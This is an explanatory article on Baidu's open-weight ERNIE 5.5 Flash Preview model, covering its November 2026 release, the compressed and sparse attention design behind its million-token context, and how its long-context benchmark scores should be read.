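# ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview: Baidu's open-weight model with a million-token context, and how to run it

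## What Baidu released in November 2026

ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is a large language model from Baidu, the Chinese company behind the search engine of the same name. It takes in and produces text, and Baidu trained it for programming, 3D modelling, office work and content production. ERNIE (文心, or Wenxin, in Chinese) is Baidu's family of models, and "Flash" marks a smaller, faster member of it. The model can work with up to 1,048,576 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run it, or they can send requests to the copy on Baidu's servers.

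Baidu released two versions of the model. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (Base) has completed only the first long stage of training, so it can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Baidu then trained Base further to follow users' instructions, which produced ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview (Preview).

### From 5 to 24 November

Baidu released Base first. Its announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), is dated 5 November. ChinaTechNews's *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) puts the release on Friday 6 November, the day the story was published, but the company's date is more reliable. Developers could download Base from Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists share models.

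Preview followed on Wednesday 11 November, when Baidu opened access to it through an API, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). The API lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back, and it runs on Qianfan, Baidu's cloud platform for AI models. Customers could not yet download the model. Baidu promised the download for 25 November, according to *文心全新开源模型发布，游戏开发、3D建模能力出色* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily story reprinted by the finance portal 东方财富网.

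Baidu presented Preview on 12 November at Baidu World, its Beijing conference, which is why some accounts treat that day as the launch. *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), from 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, lists the model alongside upgraded AI agents, new computing hardware and the "token exchange", a marketplace where businesses buy access to models from many suppliers. Baidu (2026) named the exchange in the headline of its press release that day. Sun Tianxiang, who heads Baidu's foundation model research and development, introduced Preview and joked about its long name. According to *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*, from the Chinese technology and business site 钛媒体, Sun said the team was working to drop the "Preview" suffix as soon as it could.

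Baidu released the model for download on Tuesday 24 November, a day ahead of schedule, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Both TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) and 爱范儿's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) give that date. The second, from a Chinese technology magazine, adds that the files went up on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, as well as on Hugging Face. However, Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model's documentation, lists one of the Hugging Face repositories as published on 23 November. Companies often set up a repository before they announce it, which may explain the discrepancy.

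### Tokens, weights and memory

Suppose a company keeps its main product's source code in a repository of 800,000 tokens, or about 80,000 lines at ten tokens a line. Customers report that the program sometimes logs them out. A programmer wants the model to find the cause, which is in a different file from the symptom.

Everything the model works with on this job has to fit in its context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that it can handle at once. The window holds 1,048,576 tokens, so the repository leaves 248,576 for the programmer's request, the model's reasoning, the results of any tests it runs and the answer. The whole repository would not fit in a 128,000-token window. The programmer would have to split it into at least seven pieces, and the two files that matter might end up in different ones.

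The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed. A model has "open weights" when anyone may download these numbers, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Baidu puts the total at 280 billion. (Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection on Hugging Face shows 286 billion for Base, but both figures refer to the same model.) The company in the example would have to send all 800,000 tokens of its code to Baidu's servers if it used the API, but it can keep the code on its own machines if it downloads the weights and runs the model there.

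The model uses only 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters to process any given token. It can do this because it is a mixture of experts, or MoE. Much of the network consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A token from a database query and a token from a comment in English may well go to different experts. This reduces the amount of calculation, but the machine still has to keep all 280 billion parameters accessible, because the router will use a great many experts over 800,000 tokens and there is no way to predict which ones.

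Those parameters got their values in pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Baidu pre-trained Base from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens, about 42 million times the length of the example repository. It says it chose the data to favour abilities that are hard to add later, including code at the scale of whole repositories and the understanding of long texts. Pre-training used contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so Base never processed anything as long as the 800,000-token repository in one piece at that stage. The advertised million tokens is the length that Baidu says Base "supports" for further training and for use.

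To predict a token well, the model must draw on earlier ones, and it does this through attention. When it comes to the line that logs a customer out, it needs to find the place, perhaps 600,000 tokens back, where the program sets how long a login lasts. Each attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what this token is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). The layer compares the current token's query q with the key k of each earlier token j and gives that token a weight

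a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d),

where d is the length of the key and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. The weights add up to one. The layer then outputs the average of the values, weighted by the a_j. If training has gone well, the setting for the login time gets a high weight and most of the other 800,000 tokens get almost none.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the model writes its answer, so the software calculates them once and stores them in the KV cache. This avoids a great deal of repeated work, but the cache takes up memory in proportion to the length of the text. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 43 layers. If each layer kept a separate entry for every token, as in the textbook design, the repository alone would fill 34.4 million entries, and the model would consult all of them for each new token. Long inputs would then require a lot of memory and time.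 Baidu says it considered the size of the cache along with the other resources needed to run the model when it designed the architecture.

### What post-training added

If the programmer gave Base the repository followed by the sentence "Find out why customers get logged out", Base might continue with a second complaint or more code. Lines like that often appear in lists of similar lines in its training text, so continuing the list is a good prediction. Post-training, the further training that follows pre-training, teaches a model to treat the sentence as a request. It can also teach the model to reason at length before answering and to use tools, for example to run a test and read the error message.

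According to Baidu's announcement, the Base weights date from before both post-training and "mid-training", a loosely defined stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers typically train the model on more selective data or longer documents. TechNode notes that Preview has the same architecture as Base and the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the example repository comes to 800,000 tokens in either. The two models also have the same number of parameters and differ only in the values of those parameters.

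Baidu's post-training process is clearer for an earlier model, ERNIE 5.1. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* describes four stages. Baidu first trained the model on a broad set of worked examples. It then trained separate specialist versions for code, reasoning and agent tasks, had a single model learn from all the specialists at once, and finished with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on open-ended conversation and creative work. Training the specialists separately was meant to prevent gains in one skill from weakening another. Baidu may well have used a similar process for Preview, but the launch coverage mostly describes the practice material used to train it.

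That material leans heavily towards agent workflows, or long jobs with many steps where the model plans, calls tools, checks the results and continues. According to 东方财富网, the coding work ranged from repairs in real codebases to building complex applications from scratch, with special training for game development. For 3D modelling, Baidu trained the model to use Blender, a 3D graphics program, and CAD software. For office work in fields such as finance and law, it built 300,000 workspaces holding 10 million reference files of more than 40 types. The average is about 33 files per workspace, so most must have been small, but some were corporate collections of a thousand files or more. For video, it built over 150,000 practice environments covering scripts, storyboards, images and voice-over. The finished footage came to about 5,300 minutes, or roughly two seconds per environment, so either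 the clips were very short or most environments covered only part of the process. All of these are Baidu's own counts, and they are a guide to where it put its effort more than to the quality of the exercises.

Baidu emphasizes 3D scenes and video, although Preview handles only text. It cannot view images, but it can write code that produces them. TechNode describes a demonstration in which Preview wrote scripts for FreeCAD, a design program, that turned architectural references into an editable 3D model. In another, it used Blender to lay out scenes and camera movements, and a separate video model rendered the final footage. For games, 钛媒体 explains, Baidu's approach is to turn visual questions into measurements that code can check. To detect that a character's arm has gone through a wall, which a person would see at once, Preview needs a test that compares the coordinates of the arm with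 those of the wall. This works only for faults that a person or the model has written a test for. The text-only limitation hardly matters in the login example, since code and error logs are text, but Preview couldn't use a customer's screenshot of the failure until someone described it in words.

### Baidu's earlier releases, open and closed

ChinaTechNews calls the publication of Base a strategic reversal. It says Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, repeatedly described open-source AI as a "wealth trap" and held that only closed models made commercial sense. The article is unsigned and gives neither the occasion nor the Chinese wording, so "wealth trap" is best read as an approximate translation. Li's earlier position does contrast with the November 2026 release, but the record in between is more mixed than "reversal" suggests.

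Baidu had already opened ten models in mid-2025 as the ERNIE 4.5 series, also under Apache 2.0. TechNode reported at the time that they ranged from 0.3 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 424 billion in total, one and a half times the size of ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Baidu did not release the weights of its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, which had about 2.4 trillion parameters and could handle images, audio and video as well as text. VentureBeat found it available only through Baidu's chatbot and the Qianfan API, even though Baidu had just opened a smaller vision model from the 4.5 series. The Decoder noted that withholding the weights was a departure from previous releases. Baidu also kept ERNIE 5.1 closed, a model derived from 5.0 at about a third of its size and launched in May 2026. The Decoder pointed out that outsiders therefore could not verify Baidu's claims about it.

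In November, Baidu resumed releasing the weights of its numbered ERNIE models after a break of about a year, starting with a model less than an eighth the size of ERNIE 5.0. In early November, the company's Hugging Face page had collections for ERNIE 4.5, image generation and document reading, but none for ERNIE 5.0 or 5.1. Baidu can release the weights of a Flash model and still keep its most capable models private.

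When it released Base, Baidu gave two reasons for doing so. It hopes to spare other developers the cost of large-scale pre-training, so that they can spend their money on the abilities they care about. It also argues that a checkpoint from before any post-training is useful to researchers, who can apply different training methods to the same starting point and measure what each one adds. These reasons explain how Base helps other people, but not what Baidu gains from releasing it or why the company saw things differently in January.

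Commentators have suggested competition as the explanation. ChinaTechNews cites unnamed "industry observers" who see the release as a response to domestic rivals, above all to the popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open models have a wide following. The timing and the product both fit this explanation. 钛媒体 notes that ERNIE 5.5 Flash roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Flash in total parameters, active parameters and context length. If Baidu wants developers to switch from a free download, it has an obvious reason to offer one too. Baidu also sells cloud computing, so it can profit from a model it gives away if customers then pay to run it on Qianfan. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences about motive, and a statement from Li on what had changed would carry more weight.

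## How the attention layers hold a million tokens

ERNIE 5.5 Flash is similar in size to DeepSeek's models, and most of its method for handling long texts comes from papers that DeepSeek published between 2024 and 2026. Baidu combined the parts differently and added some of its own. Compared with ordinary attention, the method uses less memory for the KV cache and makes fewer comparisons between tokens.

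### Why ordinary attention gets expensive

The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. If all 43 layers kept every token, the cache for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens would reach 45.1 million entries.

The comparisons grow faster. As the model reads the programmer's repository, each layer compares every token with all the tokens up to that point. The tenth token requires ten comparisons and the last one requires 800,000, so for a text of L tokens the total is

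1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 ≈ L²/2.

This comes to 320 billion comparisons per layer for the repository and 550 billion for a full window. A text eight times as long needs 64 times as many comparisons. Each layer also repeats the whole calculation in 64 parallel "heads", each with its own queries, so they can pick out different things.

In *Virtual Head Attention* (2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues at Baidu and Peking University point out that the comparisons are the main burden during training and "prefill", when the model reads its input. The cache takes up memory for as long as the model is answering, which slows the answer and limits how many users a machine can serve at once. Long reasoning requires more comparisons and a larger cache. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens after reading the repository, ordinary attention needs another 85 billion comparisons in each layer. *DeepSeek-V4*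 (2026) describes this quadratic growth as a bottleneck for long reasoning as well as long inputs.

### Six exact layers and 37 coarse ones

Each token passes through the 43 layers in order as a list of 4,096 numbers called its hidden state. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to that list, and a second block (made of experts in all layers but the first) processes the result. Baidu argues that most layers need only a coarse view of distant text, so only one layer in seven keeps every token, using Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA). The rest use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA).

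Since 43 is not divisible by seven, the ratio alone does not determine the exact split. Six groups of seven cover 42 layers and leave one over, which suggests six MLA layers and 37 HCA layers. 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), published the day Baidu released Base, gives the same numbers. The Chinese technology outlet drew on Baidu's technical material, so its count clarifies Baidu's statement but does not independently confirm it. Developers who download the weights should be able to check the count in the configuration file.

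Six exact layers can serve the whole network because the hidden state carries information forward. If an MLA layer retrieves the login time from a distant file, it adds it to the current token's hidden state, where every later layer can use it without reading the file again.

### What an HCA layer stores and what it loses

An HCA layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and stores one entry for each block. At ten tokens a line, a block holds about 13 lines of code, and the whole repository comes to 6,250 blocks.

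*DeepSeek-V4* gives the formulas. The layer multiplies the hidden state of each token j by two learned matrices. One product, C_j, is the entry that the token would have had to itself. The other, Z_j, is a list of scores of the same length. The layer adds a learned adjustment B_j for the token's place in the block, then converts the scores into weights S_j with the same exponential formula that ordinary attention uses. The entry for the block is the weighted sum

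C_block = Σ_j S_j ⊙ C_j,

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. For each place in the list, the 128 weights add up to one. Different places have different weights, so one number in the entry may come almost entirely from the word "timeout" and the next from an even mixture of the whole block. Training sets the matrices, which lets the layer learn what kinds of token tend to matter later. Baidu's announcement describes the same operation in a sentence, and its version may differ in the details.

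To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with all the compressed entries. At the end of a full window, this takes 8,192 comparisons, while ordinary attention takes 1,048,576. The number of comparisons per token still rises with the length of the text, so the total grows with the square of the length, but it is 128 times smaller than with ordinary attention.

A layer cannot use the compressed entry for a block until the model reaches the end of that block, because the entry would include later tokens. With only compressed entries, a layer at the hundredth token of a block would have no access to the 99 tokens before it, and nearby tokens are usually the most relevant. DeepSeek therefore added a short window of recent tokens that the layer keeps uncompressed, and Baidu's HCA layers have one too.

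Beyond that window, the layer loses detail. Suppose the program sets the login time in a line such as "session_timeout = 900", among a dozen other settings. The compressed entry may well contain enough to match a query about logins, but it is much less likely to preserve whether the value is 900 or 9,000, or which of several similar names it belongs to. Baidu's HCA heads are 512 numbers wide. If all 64 heads share one entry per block, as in DeepSeek's version, those 512 numbers have to represent 128 tokens, or four numbers per token. 智东西 also warns that heavy compression can lose details in tasks that depend on finding specific information.

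### What an MLA layer stores

The six MLA layers keep those details. In the textbook design, a layer with 64 heads stores 64 keys and 64 values for each token. An MLA layer instead stores one much shorter list per token, called a latent, from which it computes the keys and values for all the heads. Because each token still has its own latent, line 10,001 of the repository remains separate from line 10,002.

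Ding and colleagues compared memory use in small test models. At 4 billion parameters, MLA needed 1.12 kilobytes per token in each layer. Ordinary multi-head attention needed 10 kilobytes, and grouped-query attention (GQA), a common compromise in which several heads share keys and values, needed 4.

The smaller entries may reduce quality, which would matter in the layers that are supposed to be exact. Ding and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with five kinds of attention, and MLA had the lowest average score at every size. At 4 billion parameters, it scored 56.38% on eight multiple-choice tests, against 56.90% for GQA. But in the same team's larger comparison, with 30 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, MLA scored 1.9 percentage points higher than GQA. The small models are therefore a poor guide to how MLA performs in a model with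 280 billion parameters.

### How DSA chooses which tokens to read

Because the six MLA layers keep every token, ordinary attention in them would take 6.3 million comparisons per head for each new token at the end of a full window, against about 300,000 in the 37 HCA layers combined. Baidu avoids most of this work with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component called the indexer chooses which earlier tokens each layer attends to.

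For the current token t, the indexer gives each earlier token s a score:

I(t,s) = Σ_j w_j(t) · ReLU(q_j(t) · k(s)).

Here k(s) is a short key that the indexer stores for token s. The current token has several short queries q_j(t), one per indexer head, and a weight w_j(t) that sets how much each head counts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the indexer has two heads, with weights 0.8 and 0.5. For the line that sets the login time, the products of query and key are 3.0 and −1.0, so the score is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.4. For an unrelated comment, the products are 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is 0.6. The indexer scores every earlier token, and the layer selects the k tokens with the highest scores. The layer then runs its normal attention, with all 64 heads, on those tokens only.

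This main part of the work, called "core attention", takes the same time for each new token however long the text is. DeepSeek set k to 2,048, according to *IndexCache* (2026), a paper on speeding up DSA. With that value, the last token in a full window would attend to 1 in 512 of the earlier tokens. Baidu may have chosen a different k.

The indexer's own work still grows with the context, because it has to score every earlier token before it can rank them. Over a full window, it scores the same 550 billion pairs per layer as ordinary attention. Each score takes much less computation, because the indexer uses few heads (typically four, according to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026)), short lists and low-precision arithmetic. But *IndexCache* reports that in a model with an indexer in every layer, scoring takes up a significant share of the attention computation at long lengths. ERNIE 5.5 Flash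 has only six layers that need an indexer, which reduces the scoring to about a seventh of what 43 such layers would require.

DSA does not shrink the main cache. A token that is irrelevant to one query may be relevant to the next, so the layer has to keep every token's entry, along with the indexer's keys.

The indexer must also learn to rank tokens. *IndexCache* describes DeepSeek's procedure, in which the developers first freeze the rest of the model and train the indexer to reproduce how full attention distributes its weights over earlier tokens. They then turn on token selection and train the whole model together. Baidu does not describe its own procedure, but it reports that the MLA layers with DSA trained substantially faster than full attention and matched its pre-training loss (the average error in predicting the next token).

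Equal loss is good evidence that DSA does little harm on ordinary text, but weaker evidence for the login example, because Baidu's pre-training texts were at most 128,000 tokens long and a model can predict most tokens from the text just before them. Failing to find one setting 600,000 tokens back would hardly change the average loss. If the indexer ranks that setting below the top k, the layer cannot use it for the current token, and the model must retrieve it through another MLA layer or a later token's query. Only tests on long inputs can show how often this happens.

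### Counting the entries

With the split of six and 37 layers, the size of the cache at 1,048,576 tokens is a matter of multiplication.

| Design | Layers | Entries per layer | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer keeps every token | 43 | 1,048,576 | 45,088,768 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash, MLA layers | 6 | 1,048,576 | 6,291,456 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash, HCA layers | 37 | 8,192 | 303,104 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash, all layers | 43 | – | 6,594,560 |

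The design cuts the number of entries by a factor of about 6.8, from 34.4 million to about 5 million for the 800,000-token repository.

The size of the cache depends almost entirely on how many exact MLA layers Baidu kept, because those six layers hold 95% of the remaining entries. Even if the HCA layers stored nothing, the compression factor would rise only from 6.8 to 7.2. One more MLA layer would add as many entries as 128 HCA layers.

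The count leaves out the windows of recent tokens in the HCA layers, but even 1,000 tokens in each of the 37 layers would add only 37,000 entries. It also leaves out the indexer's keys, which matter more because each MLA layer has one for every token, for a total of 6.3 million short lists of numbers. Finally, it ignores the width of the entries, which differs between the two kinds of layer and from that of a textbook model. The 6.8 is therefore a ratio of entries, and the saving in bytes, which determines what hardware the model needs, will be different.

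### Exact tokens in a few layers, or groups of four in many

Baidu could have used the same memory differently. DeepSeek's V4 models combine HCA with Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which compresses less heavily. Baidu describes CSA as compressing the history by a factor of four and then attending to a selected part of it. In DeepSeek's version, each compressed entry draws on its own group of tokens and the previous group. An indexer then selects the top k entries, much as DSA selects individual tokens.

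At full context length, a CSA layer would hold 262,144 entries, a quarter as many as an MLA layer. If both kinds of entry were the same size, six MLA layers would therefore use as much memory as 24 CSA layers. The choice is roughly between six layers that can attend to any single token and 24 that can attend to small groups of tokens.

Baidu says HCA with MLA did better than HCA with CSA when it compared them in pre-training at a similar cache budget. It doesn't give any figures or say how large the test models were or what it measured. The result is plausible for code, where one wrong digit or variable name can break a program, but outsiders can't tell how large the advantage was.

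DeepSeek made the opposite choice for a model of almost the same size. It reports that at a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 7% of the cache and 10% of the calculation per token of DeepSeek-V3.2, its earlier model with DSA. It also puts the V4 cache at about 2% of what a common GQA configuration would need. These figures cannot be compared with Baidu's factor of 6.8, because they count bytes and include the effect of storing numbers in fewer bits. Comparing the finished models would not show which choice is better, since they also differ in training data and much else. That would require two models that differ only in their attention design, which is the experiment Baidu says it ran.

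Baidu also gave the two kinds of layer heads of different widths because they need different amounts of computation. A wider head compares tokens on more numbers and can make finer distinctions, but each comparison takes more computation. With 8,192 entries, a 512-wide HCA head needs about 4.2 million multiplications to compare a new token with the whole history. An MLA head of the same width would need 537 million to compare it with every earlier token. Baidu therefore made the HCA heads 512 wide and the MLA heads 256 wide, which halves the MLA figure. DSA reduces it much further because the MLA heads process only the selected tokens. 智东西 reports that Baidu wrote a new attention component, FlashMask-4, to handle wide heads efficiently in training.

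### Which parts are Baidu's own

凤凰网科技's news report *百度发布最新模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026) credits Baidu with proposing "Latent-Gated Sparse Attention". Baidu uses this name for the whole arrangement, but much of it is older. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces MLA to DeepSeek-V2 and both HCA and CSA to DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek built DSA on top of MLA, and adding DSA was its only architectural change from V3.1-Terminus to V3.2. Baidu's six exact layers thus follow the design of DeepSeek-V3.2, and its 37 coarse layers follow half the design of DeepSeek-V4.

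Baidu contributed the combination, with its ratio of one layer in seven and its two head widths, and added Low-Rank Gated Attention and Virtual Head Attention inside the layers. These two changes are meant to make the attention layers work better with little overhead, but they don't reduce the number of cache entries.

The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Models often learn to put the unwanted weight on the first token. With a gate, the model can instead shrink the head's output to almost nothing, because the gate multiplies each number in that output by a factor between zero and one. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Gated Sparse Attention*, the average gate value was about 0.12, so the gates suppressed most of the output. The share of attention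 on the first token fell from 47% to under 5%, and training stayed stable at higher learning rates. DeepSeek-V4 deals with the same problem by adding a learned term to the denominator of the attention formula, which lets the weights add up to less than one.

A layer normally calculates its gate from the full hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which requires a large matrix. Baidu calculates it from the query latent, a compressed form of the query that the layer has already computed. The latent is a quarter as wide as the hidden state, so the matrix has 75% fewer weights. If the gate has a separate value for each number in the output, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, an HCA layer needs about 34 million weights for the gate instead of the usual 134 million. Over all 43 layers, the saving would be about 4 billion parameters, a lot for a model that uses 14 billion per token. Baidu says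 the change also improved performance in its ablations (experiments that add or remove one component at a time) but does not say by how much.

Virtual Head Attention (VHA) lets the 64 heads exchange information after they have finished their separate work. Ding and colleagues describe two parts, which they call Premix and Postmix. Premix works on the queries before attention: it halves the number of query heads and then uses small learned matrices to derive a larger set of "virtual" heads from them. Postmix works on the outputs. If Y holds the outputs of all the heads, Postmix replaces it with

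Y′ = Y + BAᵀY,

where Aᵀ condenses the heads' outputs into a few mixtures and B distributes these back among the heads. The matrices are tiny. In the 1.7-billion-parameter test model, which had 16 virtual heads and four mixtures, A and B had 128 numbers between them in each layer. B starts at zero, so Postmix has no effect at the beginning of training and develops gradually.

Ding and colleagues call Postmix theoretically redundant because the next matrix in the layer could learn to do the same thing. After training, they multiply Postmix into that matrix, so it doesn't slow the finished model. Adding Postmix to Premix still raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.19 percentage points. The full method scored 54.50%, compared with 54.09% for GQA with four times the cache. Without Postmix, it would have scored about 53.3%, below GQA. Ding and colleagues attribute the gain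 to the way the extra matrices change training. Across the four model sizes, the full method beat GQA by between 0.05 and 0.81 points, though a margin of 0.05 is too small to mean much.

These results apply only loosely to ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Baidu describes VHA in this model as a mixing step after attention, which corresponds to Postmix alone. The test models used Postmix together with Premix, and they had lost quality to recover because their query heads had been reduced by half and their cache by three quarters. ERNIE 5.5 Flash also uses MLA and HCA layers instead of GQA and has more than 160 times as many parameters as the model in the ablation. Baidu says that VHA improved training quality in ERNIE 5.5 Flash too, with negligible overhead when the model runs, but the 1.19 points are not an estimate of that improvement.

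## How well the model uses very long inputs

Preview accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, but a programmer who sends it the 800,000-token repository also needs to know whether it can find the right line and combine it with one from another file. The length over which a model can do this reliably, often called its effective context, is usually shorter than the window, and only tests can measure it. Preview's score on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, comes from inputs that fill only about a tenth of the window.

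### From 128,000 tokens to a million

智东西 reports that Baidu lengthened the pre-training texts in steps to 128,000 tokens. Length alone gives a model little practice in looking far back, so Baidu selected long documents whose distant parts depend on each other. It also joined natural texts to similar but irrelevant passages, so that the model had to distinguish the relevant passage from the others. The rest of the long-text data consisted of synthetic exercises. Some asked questions that require several passages, some required answers based on citations, and some imitated MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains many similar requests and the model must reproduce the response to one of them, such as the third of several poems about the same animal.

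The full million-token window is about eight times as long as the longest pre-training text, and 智东西 describes no training stage beyond 128,000 tokens. Baidu may have extended the window by rescaling token positions, a common method.

Most current models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. If a pair turns by an angle θ per token, the comparison between tokens at positions m and n depends on the difference (m − n)θ. A slow pair might need 1,048,576 tokens for a full turn. If the training texts are at most 128,000 tokens long, the difference for that pair never exceeds 44 degrees during training, but it can reach 360 degrees in a full window. Dividing the angle by 8.2 brings the differences back into the trained range. It also makes nearby positions harder to distinguish, since two positions that used to differ by eight degrees now differ by about one.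 Developers therefore often leave the fast-turning pairs unchanged and add some training on long texts. The configuration file that comes with a model's weights normally records any such rescaling.

Preview may have been trained on longer texts during post-training, but the evidence is indirect. *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that this stage included more than 14 million executable coding tasks, but doesn't give their lengths. It also gives Baidu's figures for making a video, which takes the model one to two hours and a median of about 170 tool calls. If each call and its result added 2,000 tokens, the job would total 340,000 tokens. Training on such jobs would have taken Preview well past 128,000 tokens, unless the agent software summarized or dropped old results, as such software often does.

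The model accepts a million tokens without fine-tuning, although *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* says the window expands to that length "after domain-specific fine-tuning". That claim seems to come from misreading two separate uses as consecutive steps, since Baidu says that Base "supports a 1M-token context for fine-tuning and inference". 钛媒体's *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文* attaches no such condition to Preview. A company might still get more accurate results by fine-tuning the model on its own long documents.

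### What the AA-LCR score covers

AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning) is a benchmark that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025. The original version has 100 questions. Each comes with a set of real documents, such as company reports or legal texts, that total roughly 100,000 tokens. The answers depend on information from several places, so a model may have to find figures in different reports and compare them. A second language model checks each answer against a reference.

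Local Model Watch reproduces the results that Baidu's model card gives for version 1.1. Hy4 comes from Tencent and the GLM models from Zhipu, both Chinese companies.

| Model | Score from the model's maker | Starred score on Baidu's card |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 79.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Hy4 | – | 80.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.7 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 77.3 |

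雷峰网 explains that a star in Baidu's launch chart marks a score from a vendor's own evaluation. The vendor is most likely Baidu, because several starred scores appear next to a different score for the same model. If so, Baidu tested all four rivals itself, and Preview came third of five, 1.7 points behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

A gap that small could easily be chance. Every score in the table is a whole number of thirds, which fits 100 questions averaged over three runs, so version 1.1 probably kept the size of the original. For a model that answers 79% correctly, the standard error from the choice of 100 questions is

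√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.041,

or about four points. The real uncertainty in a comparison is somewhat smaller because all the models answered the same questions, but the table still supports little more than the conclusion that the five perform at a similar level.

If the inputs have also kept their original length, they fill 9.5% of Preview's window. They are shorter than the longest texts in Base's pre-training data, so a good score provides no evidence about how well Preview handles inputs of 128,000 to a million tokens. The example repository is eight times as long as an AA-LCR input.

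智东西 reports that Base did well on six long-context benchmarks despite having only six exact layers, and that long-context tasks were among its stronger areas against base models of similar size from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. The article gives neither the scores nor the input lengths, so a reader can't tell whether any of the benchmarks goes beyond 128,000 tokens. Good results at 32,000 tokens would be weak evidence that Base can handle a whole repository.

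Baidu's previous generation scored far lower on the Artificial Analysis test. LLMBase's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, a page that collects Artificial Analysis results, lists 6.7% for that model, which Baidu released in November 2025, but doesn't give the version of the test. Weak reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because the model scored 83.0% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. A limit on input length or another technical failure may have spoiled most of the answers. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview's 79.0 suggests that Baidu has fixed whatever went wrong, but the 72-point difference is a poor measure of how much better the newer model uses long inputs.

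### What happens to accuracy as the text grows

MRCR results for older models show how much scores can change when inputs are longer than those in AA-LCR. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the same six models, tested in December 2025, on its pages *Complex retrieval and positional sorting on MRCR 128K~512K* and *Complex retrieval and positional sorting on MRCR 512K~1M*. The last column divides the score on the longer texts by the score on the shorter ones.

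| Model | 128K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking | 53.98 | 46.88 | 87% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 53.83 | 39.51 | 73% |
| QwenLong-L1.5-30B-A3B | 34.87 | 22.53 | 65% |
| Qwen-Flash-Thinking-1M | 22.10 | 9.97 | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 16.55 | 4.24 | 26% |
| MemAgent-14B | 6.78 | 3.11 | 46% |

All six models lost accuracy on the longer texts, but by very different amounts. The two Gemini models were practically tied on the shorter texts and seven points apart on the longer ones. Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could likewise have similar scores at 100,000 tokens and very different ones at 800,000, with either model ahead.

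Newer models probably score higher, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. The Gemini models and Qwen-Flash appear to have received the whole text at once, while the other three models apparently read it in pieces and kept a running memory. This memory compresses the text severely, because the model cannot return to the original. MemAgent, which was built around this method, came last, but QwenLong also used it and beat Qwen-Flash at both lengths. A model's training and quality can evidently matter more than how it stores a text. None of the scores shows how well a mix of coarse and exact layers like Preview's would do.

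The attention formula does explain why length should matter in ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Suppose one compressed entry in an HCA layer is relevant, and its score before the exponential step is 7 points higher than that of every other entry. With N entries, its share of the attention is

e⁷ / (e⁷ + N − 1).

At 128,000 tokens, the layer has 1,000 compressed entries, and the relevant one gets 52% of the attention. At the end of a full window, the layer has 8,192 entries, and the relevant one's share falls to 12%. To keep its 52%, its score would need to be 9.1 points higher than the others. Real scores vary much more than in this example, but irrelevant text takes some attention in any layer that reads everything.

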